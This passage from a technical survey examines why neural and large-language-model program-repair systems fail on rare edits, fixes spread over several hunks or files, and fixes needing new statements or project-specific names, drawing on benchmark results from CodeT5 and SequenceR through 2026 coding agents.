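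| Model | Head | Tail | Head with focal loss | Tail with focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 24.6% | 8.1% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| CodeBERT | 17.7% | 5.0% | 12.9% | 4.1% |
| T5-Review | 14.1% | 4.1% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Each model did at least three times as well on the head as on the tail. CodeBERT had the largest gap, doing 254% better on the head, or 72% worse on the tail. The abstract calls this "254% worse" on the tail, but a percentage that cannot fall below zero cannot drop by more than 100%. When the researchers divided the test set into ten equal groups by score, the models' exact-match rates ranged from 23% to 42% in the group with the most common edits, and from about 3% to 7% in the group with the rarest.

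This is strong evidence that the score predicts failure, but the score reflects a revision's length as well as its rarity, because every additional edit adds to the sum. Ten edits that each occur 500 times give 0.02, which is higher than the score for the `public` to `protected` change, even though that change includes a tail edit. A long revision made entirely of common edits can therefore land in the tail, and long revisions are harder anyway. In *RunBugRun* (2023), a collection of bugs from programming contests, the success rate fell from 68.7% to 42.8% as the number of changes in the fix rose. The correlation between success rate and the number of training examples per programming language was only 0.33, but eight languages are too few to conclude much from this.

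In another experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the model reads a security patch and names the type of weakness it repairs. Each answer is a single label, so answer length can't explain differences in accuracy. CodeT5 was right for 81.6% of the head and 50.7% of the tail. Rarity therefore still seems to matter, although the gap is much smaller than in code revision, and naming a weakness is a different task from repairing one.

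### Giving rare edits more weight

An obvious remedy is to make rare examples count for more in training. Repeating them does this, but it can make the dataset too large. Zhou and colleagues imagine a dataset with one class of 1,000 examples and 499 classes of five examples each. Repeating examples until every class had 1,000 would increase the total from 3,495 to 500,000.

They tried focal loss instead, a method from computer vision. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, focal loss replaces the ordinary term −log p with

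$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

where γ is a positive number, often 2. With that value, the loss of a token with probability 0.9 falls from 0.11 to 0.001, while that of a token with probability 0.1 falls only from 2.30 to 1.87. Training therefore concentrates on tokens that the model finds difficult, and the hope is that most of those belong to rare edits.

In code revision, the first method made all three models worse on both head and tail examples. In naming weaknesses, it raised tail accuracy by two or three percentage points for CodeT5 and CodeBERT but lowered it for TreeVul. A second method raised tail accuracy for all three of these models, by 0.6 to 3.8 points, but it could not be applied to code revision because it requires a single label per example.

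Zhou and colleagues suggest that such methods fail on code because they treat labels as unrelated, whereas edits such as deleting `public` and inserting `protected` belong together. Another possible reason is that difficult tokens are not always rare. Ding and Devanbu often found identical buggy lines with different fixes. In those cases, a model will stay unsure of the edited tokens however many examples it gets, and focal loss gives those tokens extra weight.

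Adding information to the input has worked better in at least one case. VulMaster, the system in *Multi-LLM Collaboration + Data-Centric Innovation = 2x Better Vulnerability Repair* (2024), receives the faulty code, its syntax tree and knowledge about the type of weakness. It reproduced 20.0% of the developers' fixes, compared with 10.2% for the best earlier learned system. The earlier system did worse on infrequent types of vulnerability than on frequent ones, while VulMaster did about equally well on both.

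### Frequency, difficulty and repetition

If frequency alone determined accuracy, classes with more training examples would always do better. Chi, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *SeqTrans*, give enough counts to check this. They trained a model on the bug fixes of Tufano and colleagues, then fine-tuned it on fixes for security vulnerabilities in Java projects. They report accuracy by weakness class, using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of flaw that attackers exploit. A fix counts as correct if one of 50 guesses matches the developer's statement. (The percentages below come from the raw counts, because the paper's tables contain a few slips. One class, for example, has 1 correct fix out of 52 and a printed accuracy of 21%. The true count is probably 11.)

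Chi and colleagues trained a model on fixes from 2008 to 2017 and tested it on later ones. It fixed none of the examples from two classes of injection flaw, in which an attacker inserts commands into the program's input. They explain that neither class occurred in the training set. In a second experiment, they split the data into ten random parts and tested on each part after training on the other nine. The training data then included both classes, and the model fixed 11 of their 37 examples, or 30%. But the first test had only seven examples of the two classes combined, and a model with a 30% chance of fixing each one would still miss all seven about 8% of the time.

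The comparison is still valuable because it is close to a direct test, with the same classes present in one training set and absent from another. Its second weakness is that a random split can put statements from the same commit into both training and test data, so the 30% may include fixes nearly identical to training examples.

Among classes that occur in training, having more examples did not reliably raise accuracy. In the random split, the model fixed 45 of 84 improper-authentication statements (54%) but only 311 of 1,013 statements involving unsafe deserialization (31%), a flaw in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. Unsafe deserialization has twelve times as many examples and makes up nearly half the data, yet the model's accuracy on it is only moderately above the roughly 23% for all other classes combined. Both the authentication and deserialization classes are large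 enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

Chi and colleagues also sorted the fixes by what the developer changed:

| What the developer changed | Examples | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 495 | 25% |
| Variable definitions | 265 | 24% |
| Thrown exceptions | 227 | 43% |
| Method calls | 194 | 21% |
| Return statements | 180 | 17% |
| Strings | 178 | 44% |
| If conditions | 167 | 17% |
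| Refactoring | 85 | 5% |
| Class declarations | 57 | 2% |
| Loop conditions | 38 | 5% |
| `this` and `super` keywords | 18 | 39% |

Strings do much better than parameters despite having about a third as many examples, and the `this` and `super` keywords do well with only 18. Across all 17 types in the study, the rank correlation between the number of examples and accuracy is 0.44, so more frequent types tend to do better, but with many exceptions.

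Difficulty explains some of them. Adding or removing `this` involves few choices, whereas refactoring often requires changing several connected statements together. SeqTrans receives some of the connected code as input, such as the definitions of the variables involved, but repairs only one statement at a time. Chi and colleagues give much the same explanation and add that some types may have had too few examples.

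How often the same edit recurs within a class matters too, separately from how many examples the class has. Chi and colleagues show two numeric errors in different versions of the Apache Tomcat web server that the developers fixed with identical edits. A model trained on one of these fixes could copy it to repair the other error, however rare the class is. The deserialization fixes also include many repeated changes, such as replacing a thrown exception with a return statement. The model reproduced several of these well, so the 31% for the whole class probably averages easy, repeated changes with others that have little precedent.

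Studies of vulnerability detection show a similar pattern. In *DiverseVul* (2023), the model had its highest detection rates on three classes that each made up less than 2% of the training data, but it caught only 18% of "use after free" errors, which made up more than 5%.

The class labels are another source of error. *R+R* (2025) re-examined a widely used vulnerability dataset in which an earlier system had repaired 38% of 449 samples from ten prominent weakness classes. Only 39% of those samples remained after the researchers removed the defective ones, and the system's performance dropped substantially. Small differences in accuracy between classes are therefore not very reliable.

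### Do large pretrained models still do worse on rare bugs?

Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models can count how often an edit occurs in their training data. Researchers instead compare types of edits that are common in public collections with types that are rare, or tasks from before a model's training cutoff with tasks from after it.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 7,448 vulnerable functions and their fixes in seven programming languages. For each test function, they also put the three most similar training examples into the prompt. They report exact matches for the 25 weakness classes that the CWE catalogue ranked as most dangerous in 2023. Because they divided the data at random, a class with many test cases also has many training examples, so it is possible to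 group the classes by size:

| Weakness classes | CodeT5 | Tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Eight classes with at least 50 test cases | 181 of 824 (22%) | 303 of 824 (37%) |
| The same, without authentication and cross-site scripting | 46 of 443 (10%) | 107 of 443 (24%) |
| Seventeen classes with fewer than 50 test cases | 29 of 380 (8%) | 88 of 380 (23%) |

GPT-4o did better on the frequent classes, but almost the whole gap comes from two of them, improper authentication and cross-site scripting (in which an attacker plants a script in a web page). Leaving out the two best-performing classes from only one group is selective, but it shows how few classes produce the difference. Accuracy also varied widely within each group. GPT-4o fixed 7 of 11 cases of missing authentication and none of 44 out-of-bounds reads.

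Authentication fixes are probably very repetitive. When Wang and colleagues left the three examples out of the prompt, the fine-tuned model still fixed 74 of the 129 authentication cases, but only 53 of the 1,075 others. With the examples, it fixed 298 of the others. GPT-4o without fine-tuning fixed 30% of all cases when it had the examples, compared with 32% for the fine-tuned version. A similar fix in the prompt can therefore make up for much of what a model has not learned in training. Some of the retrieved examples may be near-duplicates of the test case, which would make the method look better than it would on a truly new bug.

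The success of more recent models has no simple relation to frequency either. In *CVE-Factory* (2026), ten leading models attempted to repair 190 publicly recorded vulnerabilities. Cross-site scripting was the most frequent class, but on average the models succeeded in only 25.1% of their attempts to repair it. Success ranged from 10.8% for code injection to 46.6% for operating-system command injection, one of the two classes on which SeqTrans had scored zero. On code injection, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 30.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 4.2%. These two models come from the same company and probably learned from similar data, so the wide gap suggests that a model's ability matters as well as its exposure to similar repairs in training.

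Rare interfaces are a clearer weakness. An interface, or API, is the set of functions that a library or service offers to other programs. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) found that GPT-4o and a range of smaller models all made many more invalid calls to rarely used cloud service interfaces than to common ones. In *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025), four small models invented 12.75% of their calls to public libraries and 85.25% of their calls to interfaces that existed only inside one Huawei project. Both studies tested models that are now old, and they tested writing code, not repairing it. A project's private interface is also usually missing from the training data altogether, so the model needs to look it up, which current coding agents can do by opening the relevant file.

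Bugs newer than the training data can test whether a model does well on older bugs because it has already seen the answers. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) collected recent GitHub issues and found that the best combination of agent and model resolved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% on the older SWE-bench Verified. The older tasks may also be easier, because people had screened them. Within the new collection, the best combination resolved 22.96% of issues from projects that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.89% of those from other projects, although the other projects were generally smaller and simpler. Familiarity with a project therefore seems to help by several percentage points, much less than the gap between the two benchmarks.

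*Perish or Flourish?* (2026), a study of code generation, found that GPT-4o's success rate on Java tasks fell from 52.0% for those published before its training cutoff to 32.8% for those published after it. On Scala tasks, the rate fell from 35.8% to 21.6%. Rates in OCaml and Haskell, two less common languages, were low in both periods and did not fall. This pattern is consistent with GPT-4o having seen solutions to many of the older Java and Scala tasks. If the later tasks had only been harder, the rates might have fallen in all four languages.

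Researchers can check for this more directly when a model's training data is public. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) give a model the beginning of a file, look for signs that the model learned from that project, and then check whether its continuation contains the developer's fix. On three open models with known training data, the method scored about 0.9 at distinguishing fixes that were in the data from those that were not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the leading models, researchers often don't know whether a fix was in the training data. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), contamination of the older issues is one reason SWE-bench Verified can no longer measure the best systems.

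*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) is the largest recent study of what makes repair tasks hard, but it does not use training frequency. It analysed attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, at 45,769 tasks. The agent solved about half of the tasks on every attempt and failed every attempt at a third. A statistical model using 54 properties of the developer's patch, the repository and the task description could tell solved from unsolved tasks with a score of 0.863 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The strongest predictors were the size of the repository and how scattered the necessary changes were across the code. Some of the 54 properties may correlate with rarity, since an unusual fix may also be a complicated one.

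## Large fixes made of several changes

Tufano and colleagues blamed two of the five failures they printed on "drastic" changes by the developer. They gave no threshold for "drastic", and neither fix was very long. One developer made three separate changes to a short method and the other made two, and the model made only one of these five changes.

### Two failed repairs

The first failed repair concerns the following method, shown here with invented names instead of placeholders and without its modifiers and return type:

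```
handleFailure(Request<Order> request, Throwable error) {
    logError(error);
    if ((listener) != null) {
        listener.report(error.getMessage());
    }
}
```

The developer renamed the method, removed the parameter `request` and deleted the if statement. The model only deleted the if statement. The size of the developer's fix depends on what one counts:

- **Tokens.** The method has about 40 tokens. The developer changed or removed 28 of them, including 21 in the if statement.
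- **Tree edits.** GumTree lists the deletion of each node inside the if statement, so one simple decision adds many edits to the count.
- **Hunks.** A hunk is an unbroken run of changed lines. This fix has two, because the unchanged call to `logError` separates the method's first line from the if statement.
- **Files.** The training pair comes from one file, but code that calls the method under its old name also has to change, and it may be in other files.

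The model made three quarters of the change, measured in tokens, but missed two small edits in the first line. The number of separate changes therefore describes this failure better than the amount of changed code.

Tufano and colleagues say that the renaming is refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and that the model's output works the same way as the developer's. The method's body never uses `request`, which supports their claim. But the claim holds only if the rest of the program still calls the method by its old name. If the developer updated the callers in the same commit, the model's version would not compile with them. The training pair doesn't include the callers, so it doesn't show whether they were updated.

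Exact match gives this output the same score as a useless one. The problem probably gets worse as fixes get larger, because a large commit can include more renaming and tidying, and a working patch must reproduce each of these incidental edits to count as correct. Some of the fall in exact match on large fixes is therefore due to the measure itself.

The fifth failed repair is a real failure. The method seems to be a test, since it calls `assertThat`, which compares a value with an expected one. The developer replaced `METHOD_1.get(STRING_1)` with `METHOD_1.isEmpty()` and changed the argument `STRING_2` to `true` in another call. The model made neither change and instead removed a type name from the `assertThat` call.

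The two changes depend on each other, because either one alone would probably leave the test comparing a true-or-false value with a string. Tufano and colleagues also note that the developer changed the purpose of the method. Nothing in the old code indicates the new purpose, so a model might fail here even after training on many multi-part fixes. A bug report could supply that information, but the 2019 models did not receive one.

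### Why several changes are harder than one

If a model makes each of three independent changes correctly with probability 0.7, it makes all three with probability

$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34$$

The probability falls to 0.17 for five changes. Fixes to the small methods of 2019 took 4.5 tree operations on average. If every fix took that many, a success rate of 59% per operation would produce the overall rate of 9.2%.

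The changes in a real fix are rarely independent. When the same edit recurs in several places, a model that gets it right once will probably get it right everywhere, so the probability of getting every change right stays close to 0.7. When the changes differ but have to fit together, as in the fifth failed repair, one wrong choice can make the next one wrong too. Such a combination also appears less often in the training data than the individual changes do.

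Generating more candidates does not easily solve this problem. Five plausible edits at each of three places give 125 combinations, but the widest beam search reported in the 2019 paper returned only 50 candidates.

Translation networks also tend to leave out parts of the input. Hata and colleagues call this a coverage problem, because nothing in the network guarantees that it will translate every part of the input, and it is usually biased toward short outputs. If each token has a probability of about 0.95, an output that stops 20 tokens earlier is 2.8 times as probable, other things being equal. In Ratchet's translations of long chains of method calls, some calls were missing and some statements were incomplete. Hata and colleagues say the problem makes it hard to extend their approach to fixes of more than one line.

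A bias toward short outputs may have helped in the first failed repair, where deleting the if statement was correct. With the search-and-replace format of Zhu and colleagues, the model does not have to write out the whole file, so it is less likely to lose code by accident, but it can still omit a necessary edit.

Training data also contains few large fixes. The limits on tokens, tree edits and files described earlier excluded the largest ones from the 2019 dataset, and Tufano and colleagues state that they did not aim to learn such large patches. They also found more examples between 0 and 100 tokens than between 100 and 500, so the length limit kept the range where examples were most concentrated.

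These limits cannot directly explain the two failures above, because both methods were within them. Splitting commits into single methods may matter more, because it turns a renamed method and its updated callers into unrelated examples.

### What small-edit models can reach

Ratchet only replaces one statement with another, and Hata and colleagues estimated how many changes this covers. On average, 66.3% of the hunks in their five projects came from single-statement changes. About 40.4% of those passed the filters, and 41.0% of the remaining test statements contained only tokens that the model knew. Multiplying the three figures gives about 11% of all hunks.

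One bug may need several hunks, so the share of whole bugs a model could fix has to be measured separately. Hata and colleagues also tried Ratchet on five projects in Defects4J. Only 79 of the 330 bugs (24%) had a one-line replacement in their fix, and the share ranged from 13% to 36% depending on the project. Many of the other bugs required only added code, which is difficult for different reasons.

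Ratchet completely fixed one bug, Closure-46. For two others, it produced one of the necessary statements but with the wrong arguments. One of these, Closure-134, needed 12 changes, so correcting that statement would still have left 11 to make.

In *CODIT*, Chakraborty, Ding and colleagues (2018) built a model that edits syntax trees. One network predicts the structure of the new code, and a second fills in the names and other tokens. This lets the model make some linked changes within a small area. In one example, it marked a method as `abstract` and removed its body, as Java requires for abstract methods. In another, it renamed a parameter where the method declares it and where the method uses it.

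However, the area has to be very small. The researchers limited the changed part of the tree to 10 nodes, and the changed part plus its context to 20. Of the 182,952 changed methods in their main dataset, 44,382 were within these limits.

In Defects4J, 80 bugs had at least one method small enough for CODIT. The researchers gave the model the location of each bug and the correct values of any constants, and allowed it an hour per method. CODIT produced complete fixes for 15 bugs and partial fixes for 10.

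For eight of the ten partial fixes, the researchers report that CODIT repaired every method within its size limits, but the bug also required changes to methods that exceeded them. Math-6, for example, required changes to 13 methods, only one of which was small enough. In the other two cases, all the methods were within the limits, but CODIT repaired only one of two in Math-46 and two of 20 in Mockito-6.

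Thirteen of CODIT's 15 complete fixes involved a single method. The other two, Math-49 with four methods and Math-98 with two, needed the same type of change in every method. This makes sense because CODIT treats each hunk as a separate input, so it can repeat an edit that suits several places but cannot coordinate different edits.

Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained the model on pull requests with looser limits on the size of the change and of the whole tree. Accuracy fell from 34.1% with both limits at 10 nodes to 24.5% with both at 30, although the training set more than doubled. Some of that drop came from longer code rather than larger edits, since accuracy fell to 28.1% when only the tree limit was raised to 30. Raising the change limit to 20 as well made little difference (29.3%), but raising it to 30 lowered accuracy to 24.5%. The test examples also changed with the limits,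 so differences of a point or two mean little.

### Repairing one part at a time

A model that cannot make all the changes at once might make them one after another. Most earlier systems ruled this out by discarding any patch that failed a test, even if it was half of the right fix. Ye and Monperrus (2023), in *ITER*, keep such partial patches and build on them. Their system repeats the following steps:

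1. It runs the tests and ranks the lines of the program by suspicion. A line ranks high if failing tests execute it and passing tests seldom do.
2. For each of the 50 most suspicious lines at most, a neural network proposes 10 patches.
3. The system compiles each patched program and runs the tests.
4. If a patch doesn't compile, or doesn't reduce the number of failing tests, the network receives it back with the error message and tries again at the same place.
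5. If a patch does reduce the number of failing tests, the system keeps it and ranks the lines again with the patch in place.
6. The process stops when every test passes or after three rounds, which allow up to 10³ = 1,000 candidates per location.

The new ranking in step 5 lets the system find the next faulty line. Math-46, which CODIT repaired only in part, has faults in lines 260 and 297. At first, line 297 ranked 80th, too low for the system to try. Once a partial patch had repaired line 260, the other tests no longer made irrelevant lines look suspicious, and line 297 moved to first place. Chart-16 needs three edits and initially failed eight tests. The first edit reduced the number of failing tests to six, the second to one and the third to zero.

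The network learns to improve unfinished patches by training on its own wrong outputs. Training started with about 650,000 pairs of broken and correct code. Over three rounds, the researchers collected the network's wrong outputs and paired each with the correct code, which added another 2.7 million examples.

ITER correctly fixed 41 of 476 Defects4J bugs after one round and 74 after three. It also found many different patches that passed all the tests, and 36% of these patches came from a version that did not compile.

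The researchers separately examined 35 bugs that required edits in two to four places. ITER fixed 17, including nine that none of the three earlier systems in the comparison had fixed. The best earlier system fixed 12. Without the repeated ranking, ITER would have found all the necessary locations for only 10. ITER fixed 14 of the 27 bugs that needed two edits and three of the eight that needed three or four.

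The number of failing tests made a much greater difference. ITER fixed 17 of the 23 bugs with at least two failing tests and none of the 12 with only one, according to the researchers' table. The procedure explains why. If a single test fails until both faults are fixed, fixing one leaves the count at one, so the system detects no progress and never moves on to the second location. Mehta and colleagues faced a similar problem when training coding agents, so they gave partial credit.

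### Language models and scattered changes

Large language models can write several changes in one answer, and far more of their training data consists of long programs. Nashid, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Multi-Hunk Patches*, tested six of them on every Defects4J bug whose fix has at least two hunks. These make up 372 of its 835 bugs, or 45%. Of the 372 fixes, 177 have two hunks, 78 have three and 117 have four or more; the fix for Jsoup-87 has 47 hunks. About a third of the fixes involve more than one file.

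Each model received the faulty code, its exact location, a description of the bug and the failing tests with their error messages, and then wrote one patch. OpenAI's o4-mini produced a plausible patch for 100 bugs, or 27%. GPT-4.1 did so for 82, and the other four models for between 33 and 50 each. All six models date from mid-2025 or earlier and worked without the tools of a coding agent, so these rates are weak evidence of how well the best systems of late 2026 would do. The differences between kinds of bug are more likely to hold for newer systems.

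o4-mini produced 215 patches that did not compile and 57 that compiled but failed a test. When the researchers supplied the whole file instead of only the faulty methods, compilation failures fell to 81, but test failures rose to 186. The number of plausible patches rose only from 100 to 105. The extra code probably helped the model use names and types correctly, but helped it much less in finding the right behaviour.

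To measure how much the parts of a fix differ, Nashid and colleagues defined "hunk divergence":

$$\mathrm{Div}(P) = \ln(n) \cdot \bar{d}$$

Here n is the number of hunks in patch P, and d̄ is the average difference between two hunks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference depends on how much text the hunks share and how far apart they are in the syntax tree or the project's folders. Five identical hunks have a divergence of 0, wherever they are. Five hunks with an average difference of 0.5 have a divergence of 1.61 × 0.5, or about 0.80.

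The fixes for bugs that o4-mini repaired had an average divergence of 0.28, compared with 0.53 for the bugs it did not repair. In a random pair of one repaired and one unrepaired bug, the unrepaired bug has the higher divergence about 77% of the time. This fits CODIT's success with repeated edits. But divergence also rises with the number of hunks, so the result cannot separate the effect of more varied hunks from the effect of more hunks.

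The researchers also grouped the bugs by where their hunks are. The last column below shows o4-mini's results when the prompt included five similar past fixes and the model could revise its patch after seeing compiler errors or failed tests.

| Location of the hunks | Bugs | o4-mini, one attempt | With examples and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 59 | 49% | 64% |
| One file, but not one method | 185 | 24% | 34% |
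| Several files in one package | 67 | 24% | 28% |
| Several packages in nearby folders | 50 | 22% | 22% |
| Several packages in distant folders | 11 | 0% | 27% |

Among categories with a sizable number of bugs, repair success drops most when a fix extends beyond one method. After that, success on a single attempt differs little whether the hunks are in one file, several files or several neighboring packages. Counting the files in a fix would therefore miss the largest drop.

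The zero in the last row comes from only 11 bugs, which is too few to support Nashid and colleagues' description of it as a sign of a "hard boundary" for current models. A model with a 22% success rate would repair none of them about 6% of the time, and o4-mini repaired three when given examples and feedback.

Over all 372 bugs, the examples alone raised o4-mini's rate from 27% to 31%, and feedback raised it to 36%. Feedback cost about $15 for the full set, compared with $43 for supplying whole files. As in ITER, revisiting a failed patch helped more than adding code to the prompt.

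### Patch size and coding agents in 2026

Coding agents combine these advantages. They can open any file, make one change, run the tests and then decide on the next change. The leading models now score far higher on repository tasks than o4-mini did on multi-hunk bugs. Claude Fable 5, for example, reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro at its launch. But a benchmark may contain few large fixes, so its total score does not show how well an agent handles them.

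More than 80% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified require edits to only one file, according to earlier work cited in *RepoMirage* (2026). An agent could therefore score above 80% while failing every issue that involves several files. Agents often need to open only a few files to resolve an issue. GPT-5 opened a single file in 53.8% of the issues it resolved and at most three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 opened more, almost four on average, but still opened at most three in just over half of the issues it resolved.

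In *XAgent* (2026), four repair systems attempted 300 GitHub issues, and the share they resolved fell steadily as the developer's patch changed more lines. Each system resolved all seven issues whose fixes changed only code outside functions, such as imports and global variables. The XAgent system did best on the issues with the most hunks, functions and lines, although its success rate also fell as fixes grew larger.

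*Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reports a similar decline for an agent built on open-weight models. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent resolved 81.7% of issues when its patch changed one to four lines, but only 41.7% when its patch changed more than 100. These line counts come from the agent's own patches, so some of the long patches may be failed attempts at bugs that had short fixes but that the agent misunderstood.

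In an analysis of the Kozuchi agent by its developers, the size of a fix had no statistically significant effect after adjusting for how hard other systems had found each issue. This weakens the case that size itself causes failure, but does not rule it out. If large fixes are hard for every system, the measure of general difficulty already includes the effect of size, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect being tested.

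The developer's patch is also an imperfect measure of how large a fix needs to be. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) notes that agents can pass the tests by editing different files or a different amount of code. It compares the agent's patch with the developer's by ratio, so an agent that modifies four files where the developer modified two has a ratio of two. Even a ratio of one doesn't mean that the agent edited the same files or chose the same design. Some bugs with large official fixes may therefore have small solutions that pass the tests, though these might be harder to maintain.

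Small error rates still add up on tasks that really have many parts, as in Kimi K2.7 Code's near miss on the task with 20 requirements. An agent that met each of 20 independent requirements with probability 0.98 would meet all of them only about two thirds of the time.

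## Fixes that need new statements or new names

Many fixes use only code already in the method. A developer deletes a line, swaps two statements or replaces one variable with another. Other fixes need something the old method lacks, such as a new statement, a new name or both.

The second failed repair that Tufano and colleagues printed needed a new statement. The method looks roughly like this, with invented names and an invented number:

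```
pick(Integer first, Object second, int third) {
    return 7;
}
```

The developer wrote approximately this body instead:

```
    Integer value = (Integer) second;
    return value;
```

The new statement declares a variable and stores the second argument in it. The `(Integer)` cast makes Java treat a general object as a whole number. The model only changed the returned number to 0, one of the most common return values in Java.

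According to Tufano and colleagues, the model struggles to write new statements unless the pattern was common in its training data, and this one was probably rare. Names were not the obstacle, since the type and the argument were both in the input and `value` seems to be one of the idioms that abstraction leaves unchanged.

The order in which the model writes may have contributed. At the start of the method body, the old code has `return`, while the developer's version has a type. Once a model that makes a single guess has written `return`, it can't insert a declaration before it. It could still have written `return (Integer) second;`, which should behave the same as the developer's fix, although it would be wrong under exact match. But nothing in the old code suggests that the method should return its second argument. The method's real name might have been a clue, but abstraction had replaced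 it with `METHOD_1`.

### Names that abstraction cannot restore

Some fixes need no new statement but do need a name from elsewhere. Prenner and Robbes (2025), in *Extracting Fix Ingredients using Language Models*, discuss Chart-10, a Defects4J bug in the charting library JFreeChart. A method puts a text into a web page without first escaping it, that is, without replacing characters such as `<` that have a special meaning there. Simplified, the method is:

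```
String fragment(String toolTipText) {
    return "title=" + toolTipText;
}
```

The project already has a method for escaping text, in another class, and the fix calls it:

```
    return "title=" + ImageMapUtilities.htmlEscape(toolTipText);
```

Abstraction turns the buggy line into `return STRING_1 + VAR_1;` and the fixed line into `return STRING_1 + TYPE_1.METHOD_2(VAR_1);`. The table of real names has no entry for `TYPE_1` or `METHOD_2`, so even a perfect output could not be turned back into Java.

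Tufano and colleagues dropped such pairs unless the new name was one of their 272 idioms. They chose these by hand from the most frequent 0.005% of words in 300,000 random pairs. The list includes `index`, `add` and standard types such as `String`, but a project's own names, such as `htmlEscape`, are too rare to be included.

This filter also removes some fixes unnecessarily. If a developer declares a new variable and calls it `escapedTip`, any other unused name would work just as well. The filter still discards the pair, because `escapedTip` is neither in the old method nor among the idioms.

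Deletions always pass the filter because they never introduce a name, but many insertions fail. In the models' correct fixes, the ten most common deletions occur 8,946 times in total, and the ten most common insertions occur 1,690 times. The filter may account for part of that difference, but deletions could also be more common in real fixes or easier to learn.

The test data went through the same filter, so the models' success rates apply only to bugs that need no unusual new name. Prenner and Robbes give an idea of how many bugs that leaves out. They looked for names that occur in the fixed lines but not in the buggy lines, and found at least one in 85% of Defects4J fixes. In TSSB-3M, a collection of Python bugs that each affect a single statement, the share was 44%. They then searched for these names in progressively larger parts of the program:

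| Part of the program searched | Names found, Defects4J | Names found, TSSB-3M |
|---|---|---|
| The surrounding method | 55% | 37% |
| 30 lines around the bug | 61% | 49% |
| The file | 77% | 69% |
| The project | 93% | 91% |

In Defects4J, 45% of the new names are outside the faulty method. Some of these would be idioms, so abstraction would rule out somewhat fewer than 45%. The patch itself defined most of the names that were missing from the whole project.

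### Words the model does not know

Hata and colleagues kept real names in Ratchet, apart from method arguments, so that it could learn changes peculiar to one project. This leads to a different problem. A network can only write words from its vocabulary, and Ratchet's training replaces every word that occurs only once with a general marker for unknown words. Hata and colleagues sorted their test statements accordingly:

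| Category | What it means | Bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| No unknown | The model knows every token before and after the fix | 233 (41%) |
| Unknown in query | The buggy statement contains a token the model does not know | 298 (52%) |
| Unknown in reference | Only the developer's fix contains such a token | 37 (7%) |

Ratchet's published accuracy comes from the 233 statements without unknown tokens. Ratchet could not have matched the developer's fix for any of the 37 statements in the last row, because each fix needed a word that the model could not write. For the Defects4J bugs, that row contains 86 of 158 statements, or 54%.

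A missing word also explains why Ratchet renamed the variable `fos` to `copyError`. Since `fos` never occurred in the corrected half of the training data, the network had no score for it. The softmax function divides all the probability among the words that do have scores, so some known name always gets the highest probability, however badly it fits.

The correct name was in the input. Abstraction would have avoided this error by replacing `fos` with `VAR_1`, which the model can generate. Hata and colleagues suggest other remedies, such as copying words from the input and building words from smaller pieces.

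### Copying, placeholders and word pieces

SequenceR copies. At each step, the network computes a probability p_gen of choosing a word from its vocabulary. The rest, 1 − p_gen, is the probability of copying a token from the input, and the attention weights determine which one:

$$P(y_i) = p_{\mathrm{gen}}\,P_V(y_i) + (1 - p_{\mathrm{gen}}) \sum_{t:\,x_t = y_i} a_{it}$$

P_V is the usual probability over the vocabulary, and the sum adds the attention weights of every place where the word occurs in the input. Suppose p_gen is 0.2, `fos` has an attention weight of 0.9, and P_V is 0.5 for `copyError`. Then `fos` gets a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, although it isn't in the vocabulary, and `copyError` gets only 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

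Given only the buggy line and 50 guesses, the model reproduced 206 of 4,711 fixes without copying and 826 with it. The version with copying also had a much smaller vocabulary, so copying may not account for the whole increase. Adding the surrounding class to the input raised the number to 950.

Of those 950 correct fixes, 77% contained at least one copied word from outside the vocabulary. Most of the copied names were already in the faulty line, as `fos` was. Only 94 fixes took a name from elsewhere, 87 of them from the same method and seven from the rest of the class. One fix for the Defects4J bug Math-75 replaced a call to `getCumPct` with one to `getPct`, which is defined in the same class but doesn't appear in the faulty method.

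SequenceR cannot copy a name that isn't in its input, so it would be unable to produce `htmlEscape`. On the same 4,711 bugs, 38% of its raw guesses still contained the marker for unknown words and had to be discarded. When Chen and colleagues raised the vocabulary from 1,000 to 1,400 words, the share fell only to 37%, and the best run produced fewer correct fixes than before. They suspect the additional words were too rare in the training data for the network to learn to use them.

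*A Syntax-Guided Edit Decoder for Neural Program Repair* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Recoder, a system whose neural network writes a name directly if it occurs more than 100 times in the training data and otherwise writes a placeholder. An ordinary program then finds every name in the project that is accessible at that point and has a compatible type, and creates one patch for each.

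The fix for the bug Lang-57 calls a method named `availableLocaleSet`, a name unlikely to occur in any training set. Recoder only has to generate a call with a placeholder for the method's name, followed by a call to `contains`. Few methods in the project take no arguments and return something that has a `contains` method, so Recoder can test them all. Its placeholders can stand for names anywhere in the project, while those of Tufano and colleagues were limited to names in the faulty method.

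Recoder can also insert a new statement before the faulty one. Without being told where the faults were, it correctly fixed 51 of 395 Defects4J bugs. That number fell to 35 when Zhu and colleagues removed either only placeholders or only insertion.

Recoder allows only one placeholder per patch, because each additional one multiplies the number of patches to test. If 20 names fit each of two placeholders, there are 400 patches to test. The fix for Chart-10 needs two project-specific names, the class and the method, so Recoder would probably discard it.

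A model that builds names from word pieces can write any name. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that most often occurs side by side, until it has a few thousand pieces. A name like `isDelProp` might then consist of `is`, `Del` and `Prop`. The model still has to predict the right name, though. If it gave each of the three pieces a probability of 30%, the whole name would have a probability below 3%.

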